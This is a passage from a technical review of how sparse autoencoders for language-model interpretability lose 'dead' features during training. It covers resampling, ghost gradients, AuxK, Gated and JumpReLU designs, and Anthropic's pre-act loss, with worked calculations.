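Active Subspace Initialization also does little for either JumpReLU or TopK if L0 starts high and falls during training. With JumpReLU, Wang and colleagues saw features drift out of the chosen subspace while L0 was high. The method therefore conflicts with lowering L0 towards its final value, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found helps to prevent mixed features. Wang and colleagues suggest training on a reduced set of dimensions until L0 reaches its target and then continuing in the full space.

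### Deaths that begin during training

Sparsity pressure can still kill features during training, even when they start well. Simon and colleagues leave this pressure outside their main analysis, but they report in an appendix that a mean-centred L1 autoencoder on Stable Diffusion 3.5 started with no dead features, and about 80% died at an L1 coefficient of 0.1. On synthetic data, a learning rate that was too high killed over 90% of features, with or without centring.

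The optimiser can also kill features that rarely fire. Adam divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size. While a feature isn't firing, that estimate decays towards zero, so the next firing causes an oversized update. With Adam's usual settings, the first step after a long gap is about three times the learning rate. If the feature then stops firing again, leftover momentum keeps moving its weights, by a total of about 32 times the learning rate.

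SparseAdam, a variant of Adam, updates a feature's weights and running estimates only when the feature has a nonzero gradient. Wang and colleagues used it with their initialisation to train a dictionary of a million features on the attention outputs of layer 15. Less than 1% of the features were dead, compared with 87% under ordinary training. The initialisation alone had left many features dead at that size.

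## Reviving dead features: resampling, ghost gradients and auxiliary losses

Gradient descent cannot normally repair a dead feature, because the weights of a feature that never fires receive no gradient. Researchers can overwrite those weights (resampling) or add a loss term that gives dead features a gradient, as ghost gradients and AuxK do.

### Resampling

Bricken and colleagues trained their dictionaries for a million steps and resampled dead features at steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000. Each time, they took these steps:

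1. List every feature that has not fired in the previous 12,500 steps.
2. Compute the autoencoder's loss on 819,200 random inputs.
3. For each dead feature, draw one of these inputs with a probability proportional to its squared loss, so that an input with twice the loss is four times as likely.
4. Scale this input to length one and make it the feature's decoder vector.
5. Give the encoder vector the same direction and a fifth of the average length of the live encoder vectors. Set the encoder bias to zero.
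6. Reset the Adam optimiser's running estimates for every weight and bias that changed.

A poorly reconstructed input gives a dead feature a better starting direction than a random one does. Suppose an input is the sum of ten perpendicular concepts, each with strength 1, and the dictionary represents nine of them. The error is then the missing concept. A decoder vector that points along the whole input has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{10} = 0.32$ with this concept, while a random direction in 512 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.044. Under an L1 penalty with coefficient $\lambda$, firing lowers the loss only if the decoder vector's dot product with the error exceeds $\lambda/2$. This holds for the resampled feature when $\lambda$ is below 0.63, but for the random one only when $\lambda$ is below 0.09. Bricken and colleagues found that their method worked better than giving dead features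 new random weights or leaving them dead.

The short encoder vector limits the disruption. If live encoder vectors have an average length of 1, the new feature has an activation of 0.63 on the input that seeded it. It adds 0.2 of each of the ten concepts, including the nine that need no addition, and the squared error stays at 1. With a full-length encoder vector, the activation would be 3.16 and the squared error would rise to 9.

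Several new features together can still disrupt the reconstruction. If ten dead features start from near copies of the same input, they add 2 units of each concept and the squared error jumps to 37. This may help explain the sudden loss spikes that Bricken and colleagues saw after resampling. When they resampled too often, training diverged.

Their schedule also ended after a tenth of training, so features that died after that stayed dead. They saw more features die with high learning rates, small batches, repetitive data and long training.

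### Ghost gradients

Resampling discards everything a feature has learned. In January 2024, Anthropic proposed ghost gradients, which move a dead feature's existing weights gradually towards a useful direction. At each training step, the method does the following:

1. Treat a feature as dead if it has not fired for 2 million tokens.
2. Run the dead features again with an exponential in place of the ReLU, which gives each an activation of $g_i = e^{z_i}$.
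3. Add up their contributions, $u = \sum_i g_i d_i$, and scale the sum to half the length of the reconstruction error $r$.
4. Compute the squared distance between the scaled sum and $r$, rescale it to the size of the ordinary reconstruction loss, and add it to the total loss.

In symbols, the extra term is

$$L_{\mathrm{ghost}} = c\,\lVert r - s u \rVert^2, \qquad s = \frac{\lVert r \rVert}{2\lVert u \rVert},$$

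where $c$ does the rescaling in step 4. Training treats $c$ and $s$ as constants when it computes gradients. The exponential is always positive and always has a positive slope, so even a feature with a very negative pre-activation receives a gradient.

Suppose there is only one dead feature, with a decoder vector of length one at an angle $\varphi$ to the error. The gradient for its pre-activation is then

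$$\frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{ghost}}}{\partial z} = -c\,\lVert r \rVert^2\left(\cos\varphi - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

Gradient descent therefore raises the pre-activation only if the decoder vector lies within 60 degrees of the error. At wider angles it lowers the pre-activation, while the decoder's gradient turns the vector towards the error. Step 3 scales the dead features' output because, if it had the full length of the error, the 1/2 in the formula would become 1 and the pre-activation could never rise.

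In the first section's worked example, the silent feature has a pre-activation of −1.4 and a decoder vector almost parallel to the error $(0.2, 0.2)$. The ordinary loss gives it no gradient, but the ghost loss gives its encoder vector a gradient of $(-0.30, -0.08)$, so the next gradient descent step moves the feature closer to firing.

If many features are dead, they share the signal unequally, since each gradient is proportional to $e^{z_i}$. A feature whose pre-activation is 5 lower than another's is weighted less than 1% as heavily, although Adam partly evens this out by rescaling each parameter's updates.

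*A note on ghost grads* warns that some implementations mistakenly add the decoder bias to the dead features' output before comparing it with the reconstruction error. The ordinary reconstruction already includes that bias, so the dead features would learn to cancel it.

Anthropic reported that its dictionaries trained with ghost gradients had very few dead features, and often none. These dictionaries performed at least as well as resampled ones with the same number of live features. But ghost gradients roughly doubled the computation. The same amount of computation could train a resampled dictionary twice as large, so on these grounds ghost gradients are worthwhile only if resampling leaves more than about half of the features dead. Anthropic found that resampling left well over half of the features dead in very large dictionaries.

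### A useful bug and disappointing replications

A month later, Anthropic reported a bug in its code that had marked every feature as dead at the start of training, so all of them received ghost gradients for a while. After fixing it, Anthropic found that the bug had improved the training loss. Some of the method's benefit therefore came from giving all features an extra signal early in training, which has little to do with reviving dead ones.

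The same update reported a big improvement on one-layer models but little difference in initial experiments on larger ones. Anthropic said it did not understand well why or when ghost gradients helped. In March 2024 it reported that, after bug fixes and other changes to its training process, it no longer saw meaningful improvements from its earlier interventions, including ghost gradients. It left both resampling and ghost gradients out of its April recipe because few features died under that recipe and it had not seen either method improve the loss.

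Researchers at Google DeepMind replicated ghost gradients in 2024 and found that the method did worse than resampling. Multiplying the ghost loss by the fraction of dead features made it competitive, but the team saw no compelling reason to switch.

This factor may help by weakening the push on the last few dead features. In Anthropic's version, that push is very strong because the ghost loss is as large as the whole reconstruction loss whether one feature is dead or half of them are. With the extra factor, the ghost loss is only 1% of the reconstruction loss when 1% of the features are dead.

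### AuxK

Gao and colleagues applied a similar idea to TopK autoencoders. After the ordinary forward pass, AuxK selects the $k_{\mathrm{aux}}$ dead features with the largest pre-activations and trains them to reconstruct the error $r$:

$$L = \lVert r \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert r - \hat{e} \rVert^2, \qquad \hat{e} = \sum_{i \in D} f_i d_i.$$

Here $D$ is the set of selected features and $\alpha$ is the weight of the auxiliary loss. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead if it hasn't fired for 10 million tokens.

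AuxK uses the features' ordinary positive activations, so it needs no artificial scaling. For a single dead feature with a positive pre-activation $z$ and a decoder vector $d$ of length one, the auxiliary gradient with respect to $z$ is $-2\alpha\,(r \cdot d - z)$. Gradient descent therefore moves $z$ towards $r \cdot d$, the value that reduces the error most.

The dead feature must also displace one of the $k$ active features to fire in the ordinary pass. Suppose the weakest of these has an activation of 0.5. If $r \cdot d$ is 0.3, AuxK trains the dead feature's pre-activation towards 0.3, and the feature remains inactive on this input. If $r \cdot d$ is 0.8, the dead feature can replace the weakest one. With perpendicular decoder vectors, removing the weakest feature adds 0.25 to the squared error, and adding the new one subtracts 0.64. In this simple case, AuxK revives the feature only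 where doing so improves the reconstruction.

In a real dictionary, up to $k_{\mathrm{aux}}$ dead features reconstruct the error jointly, so each may learn only a fragment of a missing concept. AuxK also cannot directly train a feature whose pre-activation is negative on every input, so it fails when the average input is very large compared with the variation between inputs. The silent feature in the worked example, whose pre-activation is −1.4, would receive a ghost gradient but no gradient from AuxK.

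The choice of window matters for all three methods because a feature for a rare concept may look dead between firings. The table applies the formula from the first section to a live feature that fires independently on one token in 10 million.

| Method | Tokens without firing | Help for the dead feature | Chance that the rare feature counts as dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 102 million | New weights from a poorly reconstructed input | 0.004% |
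| Ghost gradients | 2 million | Gradient through an exponential activation | 82% |
| AuxK | 10 million | Gradient through a positive pre-activation | 37% |

Mistaking a live feature for a dead one does the most harm under resampling, which erases the feature. The auxiliary losses only pull it towards the current reconstruction errors until it fires again, so the window of inactivity before a feature counts as dead can be shorter. Anthropic's later pre-act loss penalizes pre-activations below the threshold, regardless of how long a feature has been inactive. Some dictionaries with signed activations reset their thresholds instead.

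### Starting the encoder as the decoder's transpose

Gao and colleagues named two techniques that prevented dead features: AuxK and initialising the encoder as the transpose of the decoder. Each feature's encoder and decoder vectors then start out identical but can diverge during training. Anthropic adopted this initialisation at about the same time, in its April 2024 recipe. It remains in use, for example in *Explanations that Transfer*, where Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) train TopK autoencoders on representations of medical texts.

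A feature with matching vectors is useful from the first step. If its vector $d$ has length one and no other feature is active, it fires with an activation of $d \cdot x$ and lowers the squared error by $(d \cdot x)^2$. An independent random encoder vector gives an activation $f$ that has nothing to do with $d$. The squared error then changes by

$$f^2 - 2f\,(d \cdot x).$$

The dot product $d \cdot x$ is negative as often as it is positive, so firing raises the error by $f^2$ on average. Training therefore starts by suppressing many such features, and an L1 penalty pushes their activations down further.

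Matching vectors can cause a different problem if thousands of features fire at once. Consider a ReLU autoencoder with zero biases and $n$ features, each starting with a random vector of length $m$ in $D$ dimensions. About half of the features fire on a given input, and the average reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} \approx \frac{n m^2}{2D}\, x.$$

With 131,072 features in 512 dimensions and $m = 0.1$, the reconstruction starts at 1.28 times the input, which training can easily correct. With a million features, it starts at about 10 times the input. To start at the same size as the input, $m$ would have to be 0.088 for the smaller dictionary and 0.031 for the larger one.

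Anthropic noticed this effect in practice, reporting that the initial reconstruction loss grows with the size of the dictionary and warning that this might cause problems in sufficiently large dictionaries. Anthropic's recipe sets the starting length between 0.05 and 1, a choice the company describes as unprincipled.

In June 2024, Anthropic trained TopK autoencoders with matching initial weights but without AuxK, which it described as a variant of ghost gradients. At a given L0, they still had a much lower reconstruction error than its standard L1 autoencoders, so TopK's advantage in reconstruction does not depend on AuxK.

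### Dictionaries with millions of features

The largest dictionaries from 2024 show how serious the problem of dead features was and how much the new methods could reduce it. Templeton and colleagues trained three L1 dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, following Anthropic's April recipe. Gao and colleagues trained a TopK dictionary on GPT-4, using AuxK and matching initial encoder and decoder weights. Both groups counted a feature as dead if it did not activate over 10 million tokens.

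| Dictionary | Features | Dead | Live features, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | 1 million | 2% | 1 million |
| | 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| | 34 million | 65% | 12 million |
| Gao and colleagues | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

Gao and colleagues ended up with more live features from a dictionary half the size, but this was not a controlled test of AuxK because the two projects studied different language models, enforced sparsity in different ways and trained on different data. Gao and colleagues' own comparisons, in which up to 90% of features died without any countermeasure, are better evidence.

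Each feature also gets less training signal in a larger dictionary. Under TopK, a feature fires on average $kT/n$ times during training, where $T$ is the number of training tokens and $n$ the number of features. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to converge on GPT-4 grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$. The average number of firings per feature then falls as $n^{-0.35}$, so each feature in a dictionary a thousand times larger fires about an eleventh as many times during training. They point out that this trend must break at some size, because features would otherwise get almost no training signal.

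Templeton and colleagues faced a similar trade-off when they chose the length of their largest run to minimise the loss for a fixed amount of computation. In their experiments, as the computing budget grew, the best number of features increased somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. A dictionary with the lowest loss for its budget may therefore contain many undertrained rare features. Templeton and colleagues expected that better training methods could reduce the number of dead features.

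A lower learning rate might be one such change. Gao and colleagues noticed informally that it reduced the number of dead features, as Bricken and colleagues had also observed. They also found that the highest learning rate at which training converges scales as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the dictionary size, so a rate that works for a small dictionary can be too high for a large one.

### Dead features on synthetic data

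In a language model, a feature might be inactive only because the sample lacks the concept it represents. Synthetic data removes most of this doubt because the researcher knows every underlying feature and how often it occurs.

*SynthSAEBench* generates inputs from 16,384 underlying features in 768 dimensions. Some occur together and others form hierarchies, such as a dog being a kind of animal. Their base probabilities range from 0.05% to 40%, and about 34 are active on an average input. The recommended dictionary has only 4,096 features, so it can't represent all the underlying features.

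Even a dictionary feature that detected one of the rarest concepts would fire about 50 times in 100,000 inputs, so a feature that never fires on a sample of that size is almost certainly wasted. It takes up a place that could have gone to a feature for any of thousands of unrepresented concepts.

The benchmark compares five designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds for each. Matryoshka autoencoders recovered the underlying features best overall, even though they reconstructed the inputs poorly. Their scores dropped at low L0, which the paper attributes to dead features rather than a fundamental problem with the design. The paper's formula for the Matryoshka loss includes an auxiliary term meant to keep every feature firing, so such a term does not guarantee that features survive when few can be active at once.

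A design that loses more features than another at a low L0 may score lower because its remedy for dead features is poorly tuned, and a better remedy could change how the designs rank.

### Are revived features useful?

A revived feature counts as live if it fires even once within the window, whether or not it represents anything. Besides the death rate, Bricken and colleagues looked at the total loss, which resampling lowered, and the number of features in the mostly interpretable higher-frequency group, which it increased. This suggests that at least some of the revived features became useful, although the paper doesn't rigorously test the effect of removing each part of the method.

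*Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* shows how revival can fail. Neel Nanda gave dead features new random weights instead of copying poorly reconstructed inputs. About 60% of his features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, compared with 7% in Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary, where another 4% were dead. The rare features were not interpretable, and removing them lowered his reconstruction score only from 92% to 91%.

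More than half of the dictionary therefore contributed about one percentage point, even though none of it was dead. Nanda suggested that his simpler resampling method might be responsible, but he was not sure. The comparison cannot distinguish the features he had revived from those that had always fired rarely.

The evidence for ghost gradients is indirect. Anthropic's early comparison at equal numbers of live features suggests that features revived this way were at least as useful as resampled ones. It provides little evidence about how either kind compares with features that never died, and the later discovery about the bug makes the improvement harder to attribute to revival.

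The most informative result on AuxK comes from Wang and colleagues, who found that Active Subspace Initialization could give a lower reconstruction error than AuxK while leaving far more features dead. The two methods also affect features that would have survived anyway, so this result does not show that every feature AuxK revives is useless. A researcher could measure what the revived features contribute by deleting them and comparing the increase in error with the increase from deleting features that fire equally often but never died.

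Synthetic data allows a more direct check. *SynthSAEBench* matches each dictionary feature to its closest underlying feature and measures how accurately it detects that feature. A dead feature detects nothing, so reviving one raises this score only if the revived feature fires on the right inputs. A separate score counts how many different underlying features the dictionary matches, which shows whether a remedy has revived many copies of the same concept.

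On language models, the training loss remains the more practical test. Anthropic saw no improvement in the loss from reviving dead features, but suggested that resampling "low value" features might still help. This would also cover features that fire too rarely to contribute much, such as those in Nanda's replication. A method that resamples only features that never fire would miss them.

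## Penalties on pre-activations

Resampling, ghost gradients and AuxK all first label some features as dead. A penalty on pre-activations doesn't need this step, because a feature has a pre-activation on every input, even when its activation is zero. The penalty can kill features or keep them alive, depending on its slope above and below the threshold.

### The slope on each side of the threshold

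A feature with pre-activation $z$ fires when $z$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$. Gradient descent on the penalty lowers $z$ where the penalty's slope is positive and raises it where the slope is negative. In the table, $\theta$ is zero for the first two penalties.

| Penalty | Slope while firing | Slope while silent | Effect on a dead feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive part, $\lambda \max(0, z)$ | $\lambda$ | 0 | None |
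| Absolute value, $\lambda \lvert z \rvert$ | $\lambda$ | $-\lambda$ | Pulls it up to zero |
| Shortfall, $\lambda \max(0, \theta - z)$ | 0 | $-\lambda$ | Pulls it up to the threshold |

The penalty on the positive part has the same slopes as an L1 penalty on a ReLU feature. It pushes firing features towards zero and cannot make them fire again once they stop.

Penalizing the absolute value of pre-activations revives dead features, but it works against sparsity. If a feature fires on a fraction $p$ of inputs, the penalty's average gradient with respect to the feature's bias is $\lambda p - \lambda(1 - p) = \lambda(2p - 1)$. This is negative for any feature that fires less than half the time, so the penalty alone would raise the bias until the feature fired on half of all inputs. The penalty also shrinks the activations of features that fire.

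The shortfall penalty doesn't act on features that are firing, so it causes no shrinkage. But its average gradient with respect to the bias is $-\lambda(1-p)$, so on its own it would raise the bias until the feature fired on every input. It is useful only if it is weak and something else keeps the features sparse.

### Gated autoencoders

Gated autoencoders penalise the positive part. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues designed them in 2024 to restrict the L1 penalty to the one job that needs it, determining which features fire. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the conference version of their paper, describe an encoder with two paths:

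$$\pi_i = w_i \cdot (x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_i^{\mathrm{gate}}, \qquad f_i = H(\pi_i)\,\max\!\big(0,\; e^{\rho_i}\, w_i \cdot (x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_i^{\mathrm{mag}}\big).$$

The gate is open when $\pi_i$ is positive, because the step function $H$ is then 1. The other path sets the size of the activation. Both paths use the same encoder direction $w_i$, but each has its own bias. The factor $e^{\rho_i}$ is a learned scale.

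The step function is flat on both sides of its jump, so the reconstruction error gives the gate's bias no gradient. If an L1 penalty on $\max(0, \pi_i)$ were the only other term, it would lower that bias until the gate stayed closed on every input. The design therefore adds an auxiliary reconstruction, in which the positive parts of the gate's pre-activations serve as activations:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x}(f) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i \max(0, \pi_i) + \lVert x - \hat{x}_{\mathrm{frozen}}(\max(0, \pi)) \rVert^2.$$

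The auxiliary term uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so it trains the gate without fitting the decoder vectors to shrunken activations. In effect, the gate is part of an ordinary L1 autoencoder whose activations are used only to determine which features are on.

In the one-feature case with $\lambda = 1$, the gate's pre-activation for an underlying feature of strength 1 settles at 0.5, the shrunken L1 value. The gate opens because this value is positive, and the other path supplies the full activation of 1. For a strength of 0.4, the gate stays closed, and an L1 autoencoder would also output zero. The design removes shrinkage, but as with L1, a feature survives only if its strength along its decoder vector exceeds $\lambda/2$.

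A Gated feature can die in the same way. If its gate is closed on every input, none of the three loss terms gives it a gradient. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan et al.) reports that the original Gated loss needed resampling to train well, but no longer needed it when the L1 penalty was weighted by the lengths of the decoder vectors, as in Anthropic's April 2024 recipe. The weighted penalty also gives a silent feature no gradient, so it must have prevented deaths rather than revived dead features.

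The auxiliary term requires a second pass through the decoder, which adds 50% to the computation of a training step. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore compared Gated autoencoders with L1 autoencoders that had 50% more features. At many sites in the language models, the Gated autoencoders needed about half as many active features for the same quality of reconstruction. Human raters found both kinds of features about equally interpretable. Results were slightly worse when the auxiliary term was allowed to train the decoder, when the scale $e^{\rho_i}$ was removed, or when the two paths had separate directions.

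Because the two paths share a direction, a Gated encoder is equivalent to a JumpReLU with the threshold

$$\theta_i = b_i^{\mathrm{mag}} - e^{\rho_i}\, b_i^{\mathrm{gate}}.$$

In the one-feature example, the gate's bias is −0.5, the other bias is zero and the scale is 1, so the threshold is 0.5. Training the threshold directly makes the gate and its auxiliary loss unnecessary.

### Training a JumpReLU threshold

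A JumpReLU autoencoder can use the number of active features itself as its sparsity penalty:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i H(z_i - \theta_i).$$

On any single input, a tiny change in $\theta_i$ almost never changes which features fire, so the loss has no slope with respect to the threshold. Averaged over all inputs, however, the loss does have one, because raising the threshold silences the feature on a few inputs whose pre-activations were just above it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this average slope from the inputs that lie close to the threshold. They replace the missing derivative with an artificial one, known as a straight-through estimator. For a window of width $\varepsilon$, each input contributes

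$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i} \approx \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\big(2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot r - \lambda\big) \quad \text{if } \lvert z_i - \theta_i \rvert < \varepsilon/2, \text{ and zero otherwise.}$$

The first term estimates how much the squared error would grow if the feature fell silent, and $\lambda$ is the penalty this would save.

In the one-feature case with a perfect decoder vector, an input just above the threshold leaves no error and contributes $-\lambda/\varepsilon$. An input just below it leaves an error of about $\theta$ along the decoder vector and contributes $(2\theta^2 - \lambda)/\varepsilon$. The average is $(\theta^2 - \lambda)/\varepsilon$, so the threshold settles at $\sqrt{\lambda}$. This is the right threshold because firing at strength $a$ reduces the squared error by $a^2$ and adds $\lambda$ to the penalty. With $\lambda = 0.25$ the threshold is 0.5, the same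 cut-off as an L1 penalty with $\lambda = 1$, but an underlying feature of strength 1 keeps its full activation.

A small $\varepsilon$ makes the estimate noisy because few inputs fall in the window, but a large $\varepsilon$ includes inputs that provide little information about what happens at the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that $\varepsilon = 0.001$ worked well across models when they scaled the inputs to a mean squared length of one.

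The window also limits which features the method can revive. If a feature's largest pre-activation is more than $\varepsilon/2$ below its threshold, neither the threshold nor the encoder gets a gradient. If the largest pre-activation is inside the window, the threshold can fall, but only if the feature would reduce the error by more than it would add to the sparsity penalty. Thresholds are always positive, so lowering one can never revive a feature whose pre-activations are all negative.

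Rajamanoharan and colleagues found few dead features in JumpReLU dictionaries of about 131,000 features on Gemma 2 9B, without resampling or an auxiliary loss. TopK autoencoders trained with AuxK also had few. A likely reason for the JumpReLU result is that the L0 penalty acts only on the thresholds, so unlike L1, it does not push down a weak feature's pre-activations before its decoder has found a useful direction.

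The same technique can train other penalties that contain a step. One example is

$$\lambda\,\big(L_0 / L_0^{\mathrm{target}} - 1\big)^2,$$

where $L_0$ is the number of active features on an input. When too many features are active, the penalty raises thresholds, and when too few are active, it lowers them. It can therefore bring silent features back, though only those inside the window.

### Anthropic's loss of January 2025

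Anthropic combined JumpReLU with a tanh penalty and a new term for silent features. For an autoencoder or a transcoder with target $y$, the loss is

$$L = \lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2 + \lambda_S \sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\, f_i \lVert d_i \rVert\big) + \lambda_P \sum_i \max(0,\; \theta_i - z_i)\, \lVert d_i \rVert.$$

The last term, the pre-act loss, penalizes the amount by which a pre-activation falls below the threshold. Anthropic's printed formula has $f_i$ in place of $z_i$, for reasons discussed below. The settings are $c = 4$, $\varepsilon = 2$ and $\lambda_P = 3 \times 10^{-6}$. Anthropic mentions values of about 10 for $\lambda_S$ and calls 20 a reasonable default. It scales the data so that inputs in $n$ dimensions have an average length of $\sqrt{n}$.

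On that scale, inputs in 4,096 dimensions have an average length of 64, so the $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 in Rajamanoharan and colleagues' original JumpReLU method corresponds to about 0.064. Anthropic's window is about 30 times as wide, and a pre-activation up to 1 below the threshold still gives the threshold a gradient.

Besides acting on the thresholds, the tanh penalty pushes down the pre-activations of firing features through $f_i$ and shortens their decoder vectors. With $\lambda_S = 10$ and a decoder vector of length one, its slope is 34 at an activation of 0.1, 2.8 at 0.5 and 0.05 at 1. The penalty therefore barely shrinks strong features but pushes weak ones steeply towards inactivity. This restores the pressure that kills features under L1, which may be why this recipe benefits from a term that pushes inactive features back towards firing.

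Anthropic raises $\lambda_S$ linearly from zero over all of training, rather than over the first 5% as in its April 2024 recipe. In the one-feature case, the penalty on a strong feature levels off at about $\lambda_S$, so using the feature lowers the loss only if its strength is above $\sqrt{\lambda_S}$. With a final $\lambda_S$ of 10, this threshold rises from about 2.2 halfway through training to about 3.2 at the end.

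### Starting every feature at a chosen firing rate

Anthropic also changed how training starts. It runs a sample of the data through the new encoder and chooses each feature's bias so that the feature fires on a fraction $10{,}000/m$ of the inputs, where $m$ is the number of features. On average, about 10,000 features then fire on each input, whatever the size of the dictionary. The rate is 7.6% for 131,072 features and 1% for a million. (For dictionaries with fewer than 10,000 features the fraction would exceed 1, so they need a different target.)

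If a feature's dot product with the input is approximately normal, with standard deviation $s$, the required bias is

$$b_i = \theta_i - w_i \cdot \mu - s\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{10{,}000}{m}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the average input. The second term removes the constant shift that leaves features dead at initialisation on some models, as mean-centring does. The last term lowers the bias again by enough standard deviations to reach the target rate, which is 1.43 for 131,072 features and 2.33 for a million.

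For autoencoders, the encoder starts as a scaled copy of the decoder, $W_{\mathrm{enc}} = \frac{n}{m} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\top}$. The factor $n/m$ keeps the initial reconstruction from growing with the size of the dictionary, as it did in the April 2024 recipe. Anthropic draws each decoder entry uniformly between $-1/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/\sqrt{n}$. If half of the features fired, with no biases or thresholds, the average reconstruction would be about a sixth of the input for any $m$.

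The initial value of the thresholds is ambiguous. Anthropic writes the threshold as $e^t$ and gives 0.1 as the initial value of $t$, which makes the threshold 1.1. *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, from the documentation of the open-source library SAELens, reproduces Anthropic's settings with an initial threshold of 0.1. A rough calculation for 131,072 features and normally distributed inputs in 4,096 dimensions supports 0.1. Each feature that fires has an activation just above the threshold, so the initial reconstruction is about 0.3 times the length of the input with a threshold of 0.1 and about three times its length with 1.1.

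In the same example, pre-activations start within about 0.1 of the threshold, well inside the window, so every threshold can be trained from the first step. Anthropic thinks this initialisation is important for avoiding dead features but gives no measurements of its effect.

The initialisation also makes L0 start near 10,000 and fall during training. Lowering L0 during training worked better than raising it in the synthetic experiments of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso.

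### What the pre-act loss does to a silent feature

Anthropic's printed formula, $\lambda_P \sum_i \max(0, \theta_i - f_i)\lVert d_i \rVert$, would not update the encoder if taken literally. A silent feature has $f_i = 0$ however far its pre-activation is below the threshold, so its penalty is $\lambda_P \theta_i \lVert d_i \rVert$, which does not depend on the pre-activation. The penalty could only lower the threshold and shorten the decoder vector, and a feature with negative pre-activations would stay dead.

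Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who followed Anthropic's recipe, write the loss with the pre-activation. This version matches the term's name and Anthropic's remark that the term provides a gradient whenever a feature is inactive. The gradients on an input where the feature is inactive are as follows.

| Parameter | Gradient of the pre-act loss | Effect of a gradient descent step |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder vector $w_i$ | $-\lambda_P \lVert d_i \rVert\, x$ | Moves towards the input |
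| Encoder bias $b_i$ | $-\lambda_P \lVert d_i \rVert$ | Rises |
| Threshold $\theta_i$ | $\lambda_P \lVert d_i \rVert$ | Falls |
| Decoder vector $d_i$ | $\lambda_P (\theta_i - z_i)\, d_i / \lVert d_i \rVert$ | Gets shorter without turning |

While the feature fires, all four gradients are zero. As in the weighted L1 penalty, the factor $\lVert d_i \rVert$ prevents the autoencoder from lowering the penalty by rescaling.

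None of these gradients contains the reconstruction error $r$. For example, in the JumpReLU row of the first section's worked example, the third feature has a pre-activation of 1.6 and a threshold of 3, and the other two features already reconstruct the input $(2, 0.5)$ perfectly. The pre-act loss still moves the third feature's encoder vector along $(2, 0.5)$, raises its bias and lowers its threshold, even though firing could only make the reconstruction worse.

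A dead feature does not activate on any input, so the average gradient for its encoder vector is $-\lambda_P \lVert d_i \rVert\, \mu$. Gradient descent therefore turns the encoder vector towards the average input $\mu$, which contains no information about what the dictionary is missing. Once the feature activates, the reconstruction loss can train it to represent something useful. Ghost gradients and AuxK instead train the feature on the current reconstruction error while it is still dead.

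The bias rises equally for all inputs, so the feature fires first on those with the largest $w_i \cdot x$. These may resemble the inputs it responded to before it died. Resampling would discard the feature's existing direction.

Anthropic applies the penalty to all features that don't fire on an input, including healthy features that are silent only because their concept is absent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe it as a penalty for all dead features, but their formula doesn't restrict it to those. If it applied only to dead features, it would need a window of inactivity to identify them, as AuxK does, but it would no longer affect healthy ones.

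The Kempner Institute, an AI research institute at Harvard, has published code for a simpler term of this kind. The code takes the average pre-activation of the features that did not fire anywhere in the current batch, multiplies it by 0.001, and subtracts the result from the loss. Minimising the loss therefore raises those pre-activations. With batches of 4,096 inputs, a live feature that fires once in 10,000 inputs would count as dead in about two-thirds of batches.

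### Why the coefficient is so small

The pre-act loss matters even with a coefficient of only $3 \times 10^{-6}$, compared with a $\lambda_S$ of 10, because it acts on far more inputs than the tanh penalty. With a million features and an L0 of 100, an average feature fires on one input in 10,000. The tanh penalty acts on that one input and the pre-act loss on the other 9,999. If the slopes were equal in size, the pre-act loss would outweigh the tanh penalty by a factor of about 10,000 and drive every feature to fire constantly. Anthropic therefore says that $\lambda_P$ should be smaller than the other coefficients by a factor of the typical firing frequency.

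For a useless feature, one whose decoder vector has nothing to do with the error, the balance is easy to calculate. Let $g$ be the slope of the sparsity penalty when the feature fires, $p$ its firing frequency and 1 the length of its decoder vector. The average gradient for its bias is

$$p\,g - (1-p)\,\lambda_P,$$

which is zero when $p$ is about $\lambda_P / g$. With $\lambda_S = 10$, the slope $g$ is 34 for a feature that fires at an activation of 0.1, and the balance is at about one firing in 11 million inputs. For a feature that fires at 0.5, it is at about one in a million. The real dynamics are more complicated, since the threshold also moves, but the calculation shows what kind of feature the pre-act loss can maintain.

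Such a feature may count as alive without contributing anything. If it fires once per million tokens, it will almost certainly fire in a sample of 10 million.

The balance also depends on the dictionary size $m$. At a fixed L0, the average firing frequency falls in proportion to $1/m$, so a $\lambda_P$ that is safe for 131,072 features makes the penalty about eight times as strong, relative to the other terms, in a dictionary of a million. Anthropic gives a single value and no rule for changing it.

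The coefficient matters much less for features that have been dead for a long time. Under a steady gradient, Adam moves a parameter by about the learning rate per step, however small the gradient is. At Anthropic's default learning rate of 0.0002, the bias alone would take 5,000 steps to close a gap of 1.

Changes to the encoder vector can raise a dead feature's pre-activation much faster than changes to the bias if the average input is not zero. Anthropic's recipe allows this because it rescales the data without centring it. Suppose the input has 4,096 coordinates, each with an average of 0.1 or −0.1. If every encoder weight moves by 0.0002 per step, with the same sign as its coordinate's average, the pre-activation rises by about 0.08 per step, 400 times as fast as through the bias. The feature may then become active again with a strong response to what all inputs have in common.

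This fast recovery starts only after Adam's record of earlier, larger gradients has faded. With Anthropic's decay rate of 0.999, the recorded gradient size takes about 23,000 steps to fall by a factor of 100,000. Meanwhile, the same rescaling shortens the dead feature's decoder vector, and no other part of the loss counteracts this. A revived feature may therefore have to learn its decoder direction almost from scratch.

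### What tests of the recipe have shown

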